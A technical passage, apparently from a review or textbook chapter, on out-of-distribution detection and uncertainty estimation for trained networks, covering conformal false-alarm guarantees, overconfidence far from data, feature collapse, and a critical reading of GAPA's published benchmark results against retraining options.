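A module can promise that it will rarely raise an alarm on ordinary inputs, whatever score it uses. The promise rests on the conformal p-value, which Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study in detail. It needs $n$ ordinary inputs that played no part in training the network or building the module. They need no labels. If $s_1, \dots, s_n$ are their scores, and higher scores mean less familiar, the p-value of a new input $x$ is

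$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s(x)\}}{n+1}.$$

The derivation assumes only that the new input is also ordinary and is exchangeable with the held-out ones. If no two scores are equal, the new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to $n+1$ when all the scores are sorted from highest to lowest. The numerator of $p(x)$ is that rank, so the chance that $p(x)$ is at most $t$ is $\lfloor (n+1)t \rfloor/(n+1)$, which is never more than $t$. Ties can only make the p-value larger, so the bound still holds.

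With $n = 999$ held-out inputs and a threshold of 1%, the module raises an alarm if the new score is among the 10 highest of the 1,000 scores. An ordinary input has exactly a 10 in 1,000 chance of ranking that high. With fewer than 99 held-out inputs, the smallest possible p-value is above 1%, so the module would never raise an alarm at that threshold.

The held-out inputs must be fresh because training inputs tend to look more familiar to the network than fresh ones do, which breaks the symmetry. In the earlier example, where activations spread 1.5 times as widely for fresh inputs, a threshold that flags 1% of the cached training inputs flags 8.6% of ordinary fresh ones. Trying several layers and keeping the one that performs best on the held-out inputs also breaks the symmetry, as does treating near-copies, such as several scans of one patient, as separate draws.

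The guarantee doesn't cover how many unfamiliar inputs the module will catch, because its derivation doesn't involve their distribution. A purely random score fully meets the guarantee, yet it flags only 1% of unfamiliar inputs, the same rate as for ordinary ones. A score that rates unfamiliar inputs as more familiar than ordinary ones, as the first-layer score did with house numbers, can also meet the guarantee while catching almost none of them.

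The guarantee holds only on average over inputs, like the coverage of conformal prediction sets. If 1% of a hospital's ordinary scans come from an unusual type of scanner, the module could flag all of those and no others.

Most alarms can be false even when the false-alarm rate is only 1%. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar and the module catches half of them. It raises 50 correct alarms and about 99 false ones, so two thirds of its alarms are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits this share. It sorts the $m$ p-values of a batch from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th p-value is at most $k\alpha/m$, and flags the $k$ inputs with the smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that the expected share of false alarms is then at most $\alpha$, even though all the p-values depend on the same held-out scores.

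The procedure can require many held-out inputs. With $n = 999$, no p-value is below 0.001. For the procedure to flag any input in a batch of 10,000 at $\alpha = 10\%$, at least 100 inputs would have to score above every held-out input. With $n = 9{,}999$, 10 would be enough.

Other ways of combining the p-values can fail because the p-values all depend on the same held-out set, so they are not independent. Fisher's method, which adds up their logarithms to test whether a batch contains any unfamiliar inputs, assumes independence. Bates and colleagues calculate that, for large samples, the test's false-alarm rate is 20.5% instead of the intended 5% when the batch is three times the size of the held-out set.

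### What one held-out set can promise

The 1% is also an average over all the held-out sets that someone might have collected. An operator collects one set and uses it for every later input, so the operator's long-run false-alarm rate may be higher or lower than 1%.

Bates and colleagues use a known result to say how much it varies. With $\ell = \lfloor (n+1)\alpha \rfloor$, the module raises an alarm when a score exceeds the $\ell$-th highest held-out score. If the scores have a continuous distribution, the share of ordinary inputs above that cut-off behaves like the $\ell$-th smallest of $n$ random numbers between 0 and 1, so

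$$\text{false-alarm rate} \sim \text{Beta}(\ell,\; n + 1 - \ell).$$

For $n = 999$ and a 1% threshold, this distribution is Beta(10, 990), with a mean of 1% and a standard deviation of 0.31 percentage points. About 46% of operators would have a long-run rate above 1%, and about 7% would exceed 1.5%. The relative spread shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n\alpha}$, so reducing it from about 32% to 10% takes 10,000 held-out inputs.

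The conformal p-value is thus valid on average. Calibration-conditional validity is stronger: the guarantee holds for the operator's own held-out set with a chosen probability, such as 90%. For a single threshold fixed in advance, the operator can use the Beta distribution to achieve this. If the module raises an alarm only when a score exceeds the 6th highest of the 999 held-out scores, instead of the 10th, the long-run false-alarm rate is at most 1% for more than 90% of operators. This stricter threshold lowers the average false-alarm rate to 0.6%, but the module also catches fewer unfamiliar inputs.

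Choosing the threshold later requires a correction that covers all thresholds at once, and Bates and colleagues derive several. With 1,000 held-out inputs and a guarantee that holds with 90% probability, one of them raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038. An operator who processes millions of inputs with one held-out set has good reason to accept this increase.

### Far from the data

GAPA does not guarantee that confidence falls to an even split between the classes as an input moves further from the training data. A ReLU network's logits can keep growing while the variance that GAPA adds at a layer levels off. In the final linear piece of the network, the later layers multiply that variance by fixed numbers, so the logit variance is also bounded. The gap between the logits eventually outgrows it, and confidence returns to 1.

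The table shows this for two classes, with a logit gap of $4 + r$ at distance $r$ from the data. The variance of the gap is $40(1 - e^{-r^2})$ in the capped column, $r^2$ in the quadratic column and $r^2 + 0.1r^3$ in the cubic column. The constants are illustrative.

| Distance $r$ | Capped variance | Quadratic variance | Cubic variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| 1 | 82% | 99% | 98% |
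| 10 | 97% | 90% | 83% |
| 100 | 100% | 84% | 62% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 83% | 54% |

With these constants, the capped variance responds soonest and gives the lowest confidence close to the data. Farther away, its confidence climbs back to 100%, while confidence levels off at 83% in the quadratic column and tends to 50% in the cubic one.

Last-layer Laplace has a quadratic variance. If $w$ are the trained last-layer weights, $\Sigma$ their covariance and $f$ the features, the logit is at most $\lVert w \rVert \lVert f \rVert$ and its variance is at least $\lambda_{\min}\lVert f \rVert^2$, where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$. Both the logit and its standard deviation can therefore grow in proportion to $\lVert f \rVert$, which cancels. For a binary ReLU classifier, Kristiadi and colleagues prove that the confidence far away is at most

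$$\sigma\left(\frac{\lVert w \rVert}{\sqrt{(\pi/8)\,\lambda_{\min}}}\right).$$

This limit is below 1 but can be far above one half. In the earlier two-feature example, $\Sigma$ had eigenvalues of 0.05 and 0.5. For a binary classifier with that covariance and weights of (1, 1), the limit would be 99.996%, and confidence would approach it as the features grow along (1, 1). More training data makes $\lambda_{\min}$ smaller, which raises the limit. A wider prior lowers confidence far from the training data, but Kristiadi and colleagues note that it also lowers confidence on ordinary inputs.

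In 2021 the same researchers proposed a correction. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, trace the remaining overconfidence to the finite number of ReLU features in a network. They imagine infinitely many more, spaced evenly along each input dimension, with random weights that average zero. Together these features form a Gaussian process with mean zero and, for a single input $x$, variance

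$$k(x,x) = \frac{\sigma^2 |x|^3}{3}.$$

For inputs with several dimensions, the method averages this over the dimensions and adds the result to the variance of every logit. The mean logits stay the same. Since a logit grows like $r$ and its standard deviation like $r^{1.5}$, their ratio shrinks like $1/\sqrt{r}$. Kristiadi and colleagues prove that the confidence tends to $1/C$ for any number of classes $C$, given a linearised network and the usual approximation for averaging the softmax. The argument holds wherever the rest of the variance comes from, as long as it grows more slowly, so one could in principle add the same term to GAPA's logit variances.

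The added variance is zero at the origin and does not depend on where individual training inputs lie. The data must therefore be centred, and an input in a gap between two clusters near the centre gets almost no extra variance. To improve the uncertainty estimates closer to the data, Kristiadi and colleagues also apply the correction to the hidden-layer activations, after standardising them with their mean and spread over the training inputs.

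The scale $\sigma^2$ was tuned on 2,000 labelled images. At thresholds that accepted 95% of ordinary images, the share of OOD images also accepted fell from 24.8% with last-layer Laplace alone to 3.9% for a digit classifier, but only from 29.8% to 29.6% for a classifier of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. Tuning with noise images as well lowered the 29.6% to 24.2% but made calibration on ordinary images slightly worse. The proof covers only the limit of infinite distance, so mixed results at finite distances are to be expected.

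*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* points out that its theorem about confidence tending to 1 does not apply directly to images, because pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and so an image cannot be infinitely far from the training data. The theorem matters more for measurements without a fixed range, such as temperature readings from a faulty sensor that reports a million degrees.

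The same paper proves that a network does give nearly uniform predictions far from the training data if its logits are sums of radial basis functions centred on the training inputs. Those logits fade to zero with distance. GAPA cannot do this because it is designed to preserve the ReLU network's logits. An operator can avoid the problem by basing alarms on the variance instead of the confidence, since GAPA's variance stays near its maximum far from the cache, even where the confidence has returned to 100%.

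### Inputs that the activations cannot separate

If two inputs $x$ and $x'$ produce identical activations, $h(x) = h(x')$, then $g(h(x)) = g(h(x'))$ for every function $g$. Any distance, density or Gaussian-process variance computed only from those activations is therefore the same for both inputs, however large the cache. If one is an ordinary training image, the other is scored as equally familiar. This loss of distinctions is called feature collapse.

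Exact equality is rare in practice, but the activations of ordinary and OOD inputs can overlap heavily. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, tried to measure how much this overlap limits detection. They used two convolutional networks (ResNet-18 and ResNet-50) and two transformers (ViT-S/16 and ViT-B/16), all trained on ImageNet. The OOD images came from three collections: objects outside the ImageNet classes, textures, and plants and animals.

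For each network and collection, they trained a linear classifier to separate ordinary from OOD images using the activations just before the output. They call it an oracle because it learns from labelled examples of the same OOD collection it is tested on, which no real detector has. Even the oracle could not clearly separate the harder collections from ImageNet on images it had not seen in training.

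A nonlinear classifier might separate images that the linear oracle cannot, so Li and colleagues go too far in treating the oracle's remaining error as irreducible for any method based on those activations. The oracle's result is still good evidence for their claim, because it had a large advantage over any label-free score and failed anyway.

To find out how far Mahalanobis distance falls short of the oracle, and why, Li and colleagues applied principal component analysis to the ordinary and OOD activations together. They kept the 32, 64, 128 or 256 main directions, whichever number gave the best AUROC. Restricting the distance to these directions raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average and, for the two transformers, closed nearly the whole gap to the oracle. Including irrelevant directions in the distance had therefore obscured useful information in the activations.

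Finding the right directions required the OOD images. The 32 best directions for detecting new kinds of objects made one transformer worse at detecting textures, plants and animals, so nobody can choose the directions in advance without knowing what kind of unfamiliar input will arrive. Relative Mahalanobis distance is also meant to discount irrelevant directions, using only ordinary inputs, but Li and colleagues found that it did not remove the problem.

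The overlap is clearest in a smaller test, in which a ResNet-18 was trained to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then shown dogs. Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the ordinary images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. The network could tell cats from aeroplanes and trucks by their fur, ears and legs, which dogs also have, so training did not require it to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat.

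Scores based on the logits share this limitation, because the logits are a function of the same activations. These scores also rise for ordinary images that are ambiguous. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, any of which could be the correct label. When Li and colleagues compared only these photographs with images of new kinds of objects, the AUROC was around 0.6. Adding a Mahalanobis score to a softmax score helped some networks detect textures but brought no clear benefit on the other two collections.

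Better density models did not reliably help either. Li and colleagues fitted a Gaussian to each ImageNet class in the activations of a ResNet-50, then gradually worsened the fit by moving the covariances towards the identity matrix. OOD detection improved at every step. A density model estimates how common an input is among ordinary inputs, but the probability that the input came from another distribution also depends on how common it is in that distribution.

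### Does epistemic uncertainty answer a different question?

Li and colleagues extend their criticism to methods that estimate epistemic uncertainty. They argue that with unlimited training data, a model becomes certain of its weights and its epistemic uncertainty vanishes. OOD inputs would still exist, so epistemic uncertainty cannot be the same thing as being OOD. To demonstrate this, they applied last-layer Laplace to a classifier of aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As the training set grew, OOD detection got worse and approached the performance of the same classifier without Laplace.

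This argument is strong against methods whose variance comes from a fixed set of weights, because every additional example helps to determine those weights. It applies less directly to GAPA. With its kernel settings fixed, GAPA's variance at an input depends only on the 50 nearest inducing points, so adding data in a distant region doesn't change it. But overlapping activations affect GAPA just as much, so it gives dogs low variance if their activations fall among the cached activations of cats.

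Larger networks reduce the overlap, but slowly. Li and colleagues compared how well twelve models, which differed in size and training, could detect new kinds of objects. The largest, a ViT-G/14 trained on internet images, still had more than 5% of what they call irreducible error. For every model, the best of six detection methods performed worse than the oracle, and much of the gap again came from irrelevant directions.

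Defenders of uncertainty methods can reply that the methods are meant to detect unreliable predictions, not OOD inputs, and that a prediction on an unfamiliar input can still be reliable. If a digit classifier reads digits correctly on a new kind of paper, the module should not report high uncertainty. Li and colleagues partly agree. They observe that designers try to make networks insensitive to such changes, so it makes little sense to expect the same networks to detect them.

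The reply works for changes that don't change the correct class, but not for the dogs. A network that can answer only "aeroplane", "cat" or "truck" is wrong about every dog, so a good uncertainty estimate should be high for dogs as well. Both aims fail when the activations lack the information needed to recognise the error.

### Using several layers

The oracle tests used only the layer before the output, and earlier layers may still hold the missing distinctions. *Vecchia Gaussian Process Ensembles on Internal Representations of Deep Neural Networks* (Jimenez and Katzfuss, 2023) presents a regression method that uses several layers, called the deep Vecchia ensemble. It caches these layers' activations from a frozen network together with the known outcomes, and fits a separate Gaussian process from each layer to the outcomes. The Vecchia approximation reduces computation by conditioning each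 prediction on a limited number of nearest neighbours in that layer.

Layer $k$ then supplies its own prediction $\mu_k$ and variance $\sigma_k^2$. With weights $\beta_k$ that sum to one, the ensemble combines them as

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2} = \sum_k \frac{\beta_k}{\sigma_k^2}, \qquad \mu = \sigma^2 \sum_k \frac{\beta_k\,\mu_k}{\sigma_k^2}.$$

Jimenez and Katzfuss use a handwritten 9 that a network misclassified as a 5 to show why using several layers helps. Its nearest training images were all nines in the earlier of two hidden layers, but a mixture of nines and fives in the later one. The 9 was also twice as far from its neighbours in the earlier layer as a correctly classified 8 was from its own, and five times as far in the later layer.

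In regression tests, the ensemble often predicted better than the network it was built on. For the solubility of molecules, the typical error fell from 0.57 to 0.35. On two of the standard datasets, the ensemble was slightly worse than the network. The ensemble replaces the network's prediction with its own and needs labels to do so, so it loses two of the advantages of a post-hoc module.

The argument for using several layers starts from a proposition that assumes every layer maps distinct inputs to distinct outputs. Jimenez and Katzfuss acknowledge that a network with feature collapse violates this assumption. They expect the earlier layers to satisfy it because collapse tends to happen near the output, but this is an observation about typical networks and is not guaranteed. If the first layer maps two inputs to the same vector, all later layers do too.

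They also argue that the ensemble automatically gives less weight to a collapsed layer. If a layer merges training inputs that have different outcomes, its Gaussian process can fit the differences only as noise, so its variance rises and its weight falls. This does not help when a late layer maps an unfamiliar input close to training inputs that share an outcome, as it might map a dog close to cats. The late layer's variance is then low, and the formula favours layers with low variance. With two equal weights, a variance of 4 from an early layer and 0.25 from a late one combine to 0.47, so the early layer's high variance is mostly lost.

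For raising alarms, it therefore makes more sense to put the layers' scores on a common scale and use the highest one. The conformal p-value works with any score, so the guaranteed false-alarm rate still holds if one computes the same maximum for the held-out inputs. The cut-off has to be higher, however, because an ordinary input has more chances to look unusual when several layers score it. An unfamiliar input that only one layer can detect then has to stand out more at that layer than if the module used that layer alone.

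## Testing the module and deciding whether to retrain

The false-alarm guarantee holds for any score, even a useless one, so only a test with labelled examples can show whether a module's warnings coincide with the network's mistakes. The published tests of GAPA show a clear gain in detecting unfamiliar inputs, but they omit some comparisons needed to judge whether its probabilities are worth using. Retraining can often achieve more, but it requires data, computing power and a new round of approval.

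### What a sound test includes

Testers should compare a module with the unmodified network, with the same network after temperature scaling, and with a plain distance score from the same cache. The comparison with temperature scaling matters because a module can look good just by lowering an overconfident network's confidence by about the right amount everywhere, which temperature scaling can do with one fitted number. The comparison with the distance score shows whether the more elaborate method adds anything beyond the cache itself.

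The labelled test examples must not have been used to build any part of the system, including the cache and any threshold or temperature. There must also be enough of them, because random variation pushes the measured expected calibration error (ECE) above zero even for perfect probabilities. In a bin of 100 predictions that each have an 80% chance of being right, the observed accuracy differs from 80% by about 3 percentage points on average. With bins of that size, a perfectly calibrated network would typically get an ECE of about 0.03.

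The Brier score is a useful addition to ECE and negative log-likelihood. It adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the outcome:

$$\text{BS} = \sum_k \left(p_k - \mathbf{1}[y = k]\right)^2,$$

where $\mathbf{1}[y=k]$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Its expected value is lowest for the true probabilities, as with negative log-likelihood, but a few confident errors can't dominate it. If a two-class network gives the true class a probability of 0.01, the Brier score is 1.96 and the negative log-likelihood is 4.6. At a probability of 0.0001, the Brier score is still only 2.00, while the negative log-likelihood has doubled to 9.2. The drawback, as Ovadia and colleagues note, is that the Brier score hardly responds to the probabilities of rare events, so it makes sense to report both.

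Testing on one kind of distorted input is not enough either, because networks can rank differently on calibration under another kind. Ovadia and colleagues used 16 kinds of distortion, each at five strengths. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on top of 16 frozen image networks, using four collections of satellite and aerial images, and then added simulated cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the images. The network with the best calibration under moderate cloud ranked only in the middle under motion blur. The ranking by ECE on clean images also had almost no relation to the ranking under cloud (rank correlation 0.07).

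Error detection should be measured separately for each condition. Suppose a network gets 50 of 1,000 clear images wrong and 500 of 1,000 blurred ones, and an uncertainty score is 1 for every blurred image and 0 for every clear one. Within either group, the score doesn't separate errors from correct predictions, so its AUROC is 0.5. Pooling the groups raises the AUROC to 0.78, because most of the errors are among the blurred images. Such a score may help an operator decide which batches to distrust, but it can't show which blurred images need checking.

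Testers should count the resources the module uses, including the compute for the pass over the reference inputs, the storage, any labels used for tuning, and the time per prediction on the hardware that will run the system. For GAPA, they should also count how often the class with the highest corrected probability differs from the network's original prediction.

### GAPA on digits and clothing

For their main classification test, Bergna and colleagues trained small two-layer networks on images of digits and of clothing, and used each dataset as the OOD inputs for the other. They repeated everything with five random seeds. The AUROC here uses the entropy of the predicted probabilities as the score, and the test times are for the digit classifier:

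| Method | ECE, digits | AUROC, digits | ECE, clothing | AUROC, clothing | Test (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.005 | 0.919 | 0.007 | 0.846 | 1.24 |
| GAPA | 0.016 | 0.963 | 0.009 | 0.941 | 2.05 |
| Full-network Laplace, KFAC | 0.042 | 0.971 | 0.020 | 0.909 | 2.85 |
| VaLLA | 0.005 | 0.919 | 0.020 | 0.937 | 18.3 |
| Ensemble | 0.038 | 0.936 | 0.041 | 0.863 | 11.9 |

For the digit classifier, GAPA raised the detection AUROC from 0.919 to 0.963. The classifier's own probabilities were already well calibrated, and GAPA made them worse, raising negative log-likelihood from 0.068 to 0.073. GAPA improved detection more for the clothing classifier and barely affected its calibration. These results support using GAPA for detection, but not replacing the digit classifier's own probabilities with GAPA's.

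Scoring inputs by epistemic uncertainty instead of total uncertainty raised GAPA's AUROC further, to 0.976 and 0.993. The same columns list 0.919 and 0.821 for the unmodified networks. Those two numbers must come from some other score, because a single fixed prediction has zero epistemic uncertainty for every input, so its AUROC should be exactly 0.5.

The size of the calibration loss is also uncertain, because the paper's appendix reports different numbers for what is presented as the same experiment. GAPA's ECE on digits is 0.049 in the appendix and 0.016 in the main table, and its negative log-likelihood is 0.109 in the appendix and 0.073 in the main table. Random variation can't explain these gaps, since the stated standard deviations are below 0.001. The number of neighbours might explain part of the difference. In the separate test of that setting, ECE fell to 0.015 with 500 neighbours,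 so the main table's 0.016 looks more like a result for hundreds of neighbours than for the default of 50. But this can't explain everything, because the main table's negative log-likelihood is better than any value in that test.

The ensemble's results on clothing also differ between the appendix and the main table. The appendix gives AUROC values of 0.876 and 0.983, which are the main table's values for another method, DDU. Someone may have copied a row into the wrong place. Anyone relying on small differences between methods in these tables should rerun the comparison.

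Bergna and colleagues also rotated the test images by increasing angles. At large rotations, GAPA had a lower negative log-likelihood than most of the other methods. This is encouraging, but rotation is only one kind of shift, and they did not report ECE on the rotated images or measure how well the variance separates wrong answers from right ones.

### GAPA on photographs

The harder image test used four publicly known network designs with 20, 32, 44 and 56 layers. The networks classified small photographs into ten kinds of animals and vehicles, with house numbers as the OOD inputs. For the 44-layer network, Bergna and colleagues report:

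| Method | NLL | OOD AUROC | Set-up (s) | Test (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.275 | 0.885 | – | 0.76 |
| GAPA | 0.230 | 0.931 | 8 | 2.85 |
| Last-layer Laplace, KFAC | 0.232 | 0.894 | 58 | 1.97 |
| Full-network Laplace, KFAC | 0.213 | 0.855 | 63 | 3.62 |
| ELLA | 0.204 | 0.885 | 1,120 | 78 |
| VaLLA | 0.201 | 0.928 | 16,700 | 273 |

GAPA's best result was on one of the four networks, where it matched VaLLA's detection of house numbers in about one hundredth of the time. VaLLA detected them better on the other three, most clearly on the 20-layer network (0.940 against 0.907). The 44-layer network took nearly four times as long with GAPA as without it.

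The evidence that GAPA improves the network's probabilities is weaker. GAPA improved the original network's negative log-likelihood in all four cases, but on the 56-layer network nearly every other method improved it more. These improvements could all have come from making overconfident networks less confident. Temperature scaling might have done as well, but the table doesn't include it. The table also omits ECE, so it doesn't show whether GAPA improved calibration on these photographs.

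For the network that separates pets from their background, the only evidence is example images. In three validation images, the uncertainty was highest around the pixels that the network got wrong. This is the closest the paper comes to testing error detection, but it reports no measurement of how well the uncertainty identifies errors.

Methods that learn from labels can take much more time and memory on larger networks. Ortega and colleagues tried several of them on networks that classify ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. Last-layer Laplace ran out of memory. On a 50-layer network, their fixed-mean Gaussian process cut ECE from 0.037 to 0.018, but it took about seven hours to fit and roughly doubled the test time. ELLA took over eight hours to set up and left ECE almost unchanged at 0.036. GAPA is much simpler to set up, but Bergna and colleagues did not test it on ImageNet.

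### GAPA on regression

Bergna and colleagues tested regression networks on flight delays, song release years, and taxi trips. GAPA had the lowest negative log-likelihood on all three, narrowly ahead of VaLLA on flight delays and songs and clearly ahead on taxi trips (3.112 against 3.232).

These results depend on labels, because the total variance includes the noise head trained on known outcomes. A fair test would also attach the noise head to the original network without GAPA. The published comparison omits that version, so the improvement could come mostly from learning which outcomes are noisy.

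A different score gives a less favourable result on the taxi data. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends the absolute error to predictions that are whole distributions, and lower is better. On the taxi data it was 4.035 for GAPA, 3.755 for the original network and 3.384 for an ensemble. (The text names ELLA as the best method there, but its score in the table is 3.680.)

The two scores can disagree because negative log-likelihood punishes large surprises far more severely. Suppose a network predicts nine outcomes exactly and misses a tenth by 10 units:

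| Standard deviation given for all ten | NLL | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.92 | 1.15 |
| 10 | 3.27 | 2.71 |

The wide error bars score better on negative log-likelihood because they make the one large error less improbable, but worse on CRPS because they are far too wide for the other nine predictions. Something similar may have happened with the taxi trips.

The third score is the centred quantile metric, a regression counterpart of ECE. Ortega and colleagues define it as

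$$\text{CQM} = \int_0^1 \bigl|\,P\left(y \in I(x,\alpha)\right) - \alpha\,\bigr|\, d\alpha,$$

where $I(x,\alpha)$ is the central interval that should contain the outcome with probability $\alpha$. GAPA scored 0.014 on the release years, against 0.134 for the original network. But Bergna and colleagues also report values between 0.93 and 0.96 for dropout and ensembles, which this formula can't produce. If every interval contained the outcome, the metric would be the integral of $1 - \alpha$, which is 0.5. If no interval did, it would be the integral of $\alpha$, which is also 0.5. Since wider intervals can't contain fewer outcomes, no other case gives more. The values for dropout and ensembles must therefore measure something else, and a comparison with them on this metric means nothing.

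### GAPA on a language model

In the LLaMA experiment, Bergna and colleagues tested whether the module could tell Wikipedia articles from other web pages. They averaged the epistemic part of the uncertainty over each 96-token passage.

Temperature scaling had an unfair advantage because its temperature was chosen to work best on the test passages. GAPA, attached near the end of the network, still separated the passages better than temperature scaling once it had about 1,000 stored points. Last-layer Laplace did no better than chance because its estimate of the curvature was close to zero.

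The comparison shows that GAPA's signal isn't just a rescaling of the logits. However, GAPA used stored Wikipedia activations and temperature scaling didn't, so a nearest-neighbour or Mahalanobis distance computed from the same activations would have been a more informative baseline. The test also doesn't measure whether LLaMA's next-token predictions became better calibrated, or whether high uncertainty correlates with false statements.

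### Frozen networks under changed conditions

Lehmann and colleagues' study of satellite images shows how hard it is to keep a frozen network calibrated when conditions change. Moderate simulated cloud cut their classifiers' average accuracy from 84% to 34%, but confidence fell far too little to match. They tried temperature scaling, fitting each temperature on 400 labelled, cloud-free images. For the networks pretrained on satellite and aerial images, this left ECE under moderate cloud almost unchanged, at 0.403 compared with 0.400 before scaling.

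Lehmann and colleagues also tried replacing the last layer with a Gaussian-process classifier trained on the same frozen features. It roughly halved ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clear images, from 0.036 to 0.108. Whether it helps overall depends on how many images are cloudy. For example, if it cut ECE under cloud from 0.40 to 0.20, it would lower the average ECE only if more than about a quarter of the images were cloudy. This result isn't evidence for GAPA, because the classifier learns from labels and replaces the original predictions.

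Confidence was also a poor guide to which predictions to discard. As the distortions became stronger, discarding the least confident 10% of predictions stopped improving accuracy on the rest, because many of the errors had high confidence.

Lehmann and colleagues suggest basing alarms on the network's internal features, but one of their findings gives reason for caution. Networks trained on satellite and aerial images made confident errors more often than networks trained on everyday photographs, and their features changed less under cloud and other distortions. If a cloudy image produces nearly the same features as a clear one, a cache-based score can barely distinguish them. This is a correlation across a small number of networks, and one network with very stable features was the least overconfident of all. It is still an open question whether feature-based alarms can be turned into calibrated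 probabilities.

### What retraining can add

An ensemble averages the probabilities of its separately trained networks. If one network gives a letter a 95% chance of being a 4 and another gives it a 95% chance of being a 9, their average for either digit is at most about 50%. Networks that agree on ordinary digits can disagree like this on unfamiliar images, because the training data did not determine their predictions there.

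Ovadia and colleagues found that ensembles of ten networks stayed better calibrated under strong image distortions than the other methods they tested. Single networks with twice as many filters did not improve in the same way, so the ensembles' advantage did not come from their extra size. The first five networks in the ensemble provided most of the benefit.

Ensembles can also be too cautious. The highest average probability can't exceed the average of the members' highest probabilities:

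$$\max_k \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_k^{(m)} \;\le\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \max_k p_k^{(m)}.$$

If an ensemble's members are already calibrated and averaging their predictions doesn't lower accuracy, the ensemble is underconfident whenever the members disagree. This may explain why the digit ensemble in GAPA's tests had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.038.

Dropout is a less compute-intensive way to get varying predictions from one network. During training, it sets randomly chosen activations to zero. Monte Carlo dropout also does this at prediction time and averages the results of several passes. It needs no retraining if the network already used dropout in training.

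**SNGP and DDU** need only one network, but they change how it learns its features. They aim to preserve distances between inputs, so that

$$L_1 \lVert x - x' \rVert \le \lVert h(x) - h(x') \rVert \le L_2 \lVert x - x' \rVert$$

for some positive constants $L_1$ and $L_2$. The lower limit rules out the feature collapse that defeats every method based on activations. Both methods use spectral normalisation, which limits how strongly the weights of a layer can stretch its input. Many image networks have residual layers, which compute $x + r(x)$. If $r$ can stretch distances by a factor of at most $c < 1$, the layer as a whole changes them by a factor between $1-c$ and $1+c$.

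The guarantee weakens quickly with depth. With $c = 0.5$, one layer keeps at least half of any distance, but the guarantee for ten layers is only $0.5^{10}$, or about a thousandth. Preserving distances between images is also of questionable value, since shifting a photograph by a few pixels can change its pixel values more than replacing one small object with another.

SNGP replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, so its uncertainty is part of the prediction. DDU keeps the ordinary softmax for the prediction. To estimate uncertainty, it fits a Gaussian to the features of each class, as the class-based Mahalanobis score does, and treats low density as high uncertainty.

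Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, compared these methods under many kinds and strengths of distortion. They used two sets of small photographs, real street scenes, and images from a driving simulator in which they varied the rain and the time of day. The table gives the AUROC for separating wrong predictions from right ones. Postels and colleagues call this calibration, but it depends only on the order of the scores.

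| Method | 10 classes | 100 classes | Street scenes | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.815 | 0.854 |
| Dropout | 0.866 | 0.818 | 0.846 | 0.843 |
| Ensemble | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.835 | 0.863 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.833 | 0.853 |
| DDU | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.731 | 0.467 |

DDU did worse than the softmax entropy that every classifier already provides. In the simulator, its most uncertain predictions were slightly more likely to be right. This result is worse for DDU than it looks, because Postels and colleagues pooled clean and distorted images, which favours any score that merely detects distortion. They attribute DDU's poor performance to its features, which contain information about many things besides whether the prediction is correct. Stronger spectral normalisation did not reliably help.

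The networks in this study are old, but the result agrees with Shin and Kim's more recent finding that feature-based detectors are poor at identifying errors. It also suggests that retraining for better features is not enough if the score still doesn't depend on the prediction. GAPA's variance passes through the later layers to the logits, so it might identify errors better than a density score, but this should be tested.

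A network can also learn to be less confident in the first place. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, observed that calibration is often best partway through training and then gets worse while accuracy barely improves. Their method, EUA-Cal, saves a copy of the network at the point where its ECE on validation examples is lowest. It then trains with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{labels}} + \alpha\, \text{KL}(p_{\text{early}} \,\Vert\, p) + \beta\, \text{KL}(q \,\Vert\, p).$$

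The first term is the usual negative log-likelihood. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the network's current probabilities $p$ are from a target. One target is the saved early copy's probabilities, $p_{\text{early}}$. The other, $q$, is computed from how similar the input's features in that copy are to the average features of each class. Both penalties discourage confident predictions on examples that were ambiguous to the early copy.

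For a 50-layer image network, EUA-Cal cut ECE from 3.4% to 0.5% with almost no change in accuracy. For Llama3-8B, a language model fine-tuned on multiple-choice science questions, it cut ECE from 17.2% to 3.6%, and accuracy went from 81.3% to 80.9%. When Xie and colleagues fine-tuned the model on an easier set of questions and tested it on the harder ones, ECE fell from 18.3% to 9.3%, but accuracy fell from 79.8% to 77.6%. Detection of OOD images improved only slightly. The main comparison covers many training methods but not temperature scaling, which might remove part of the same overconfidence with far less computation.

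### Weighing the two

The options differ mainly in what they require and in whether they change the predictions:

| Option | Data and labels | Computing before use | Cost per prediction | Change in predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-free module | Reference inputs only | One pass, then compression | 1.7 to 3.7 times the original in the GAPA image tests above | None, if the system reports the original output |
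| Temperature scaling | A few hundred labelled examples | Seconds | Almost nothing | Probabilities only |
| Monte Carlo dropout | None if the network already uses dropout | None in that case | One pass per sample | Yes, usually small |
| Ensemble of five | Full labelled training set | Four or five training runs | Five passes | Yes |
| SNGP or DDU | Full labelled training set | One training run | About one pass | Yes |
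| Training-time calibration | Full training set and labelled validation examples | One run, plus the early copy | Same as the original | Yes |

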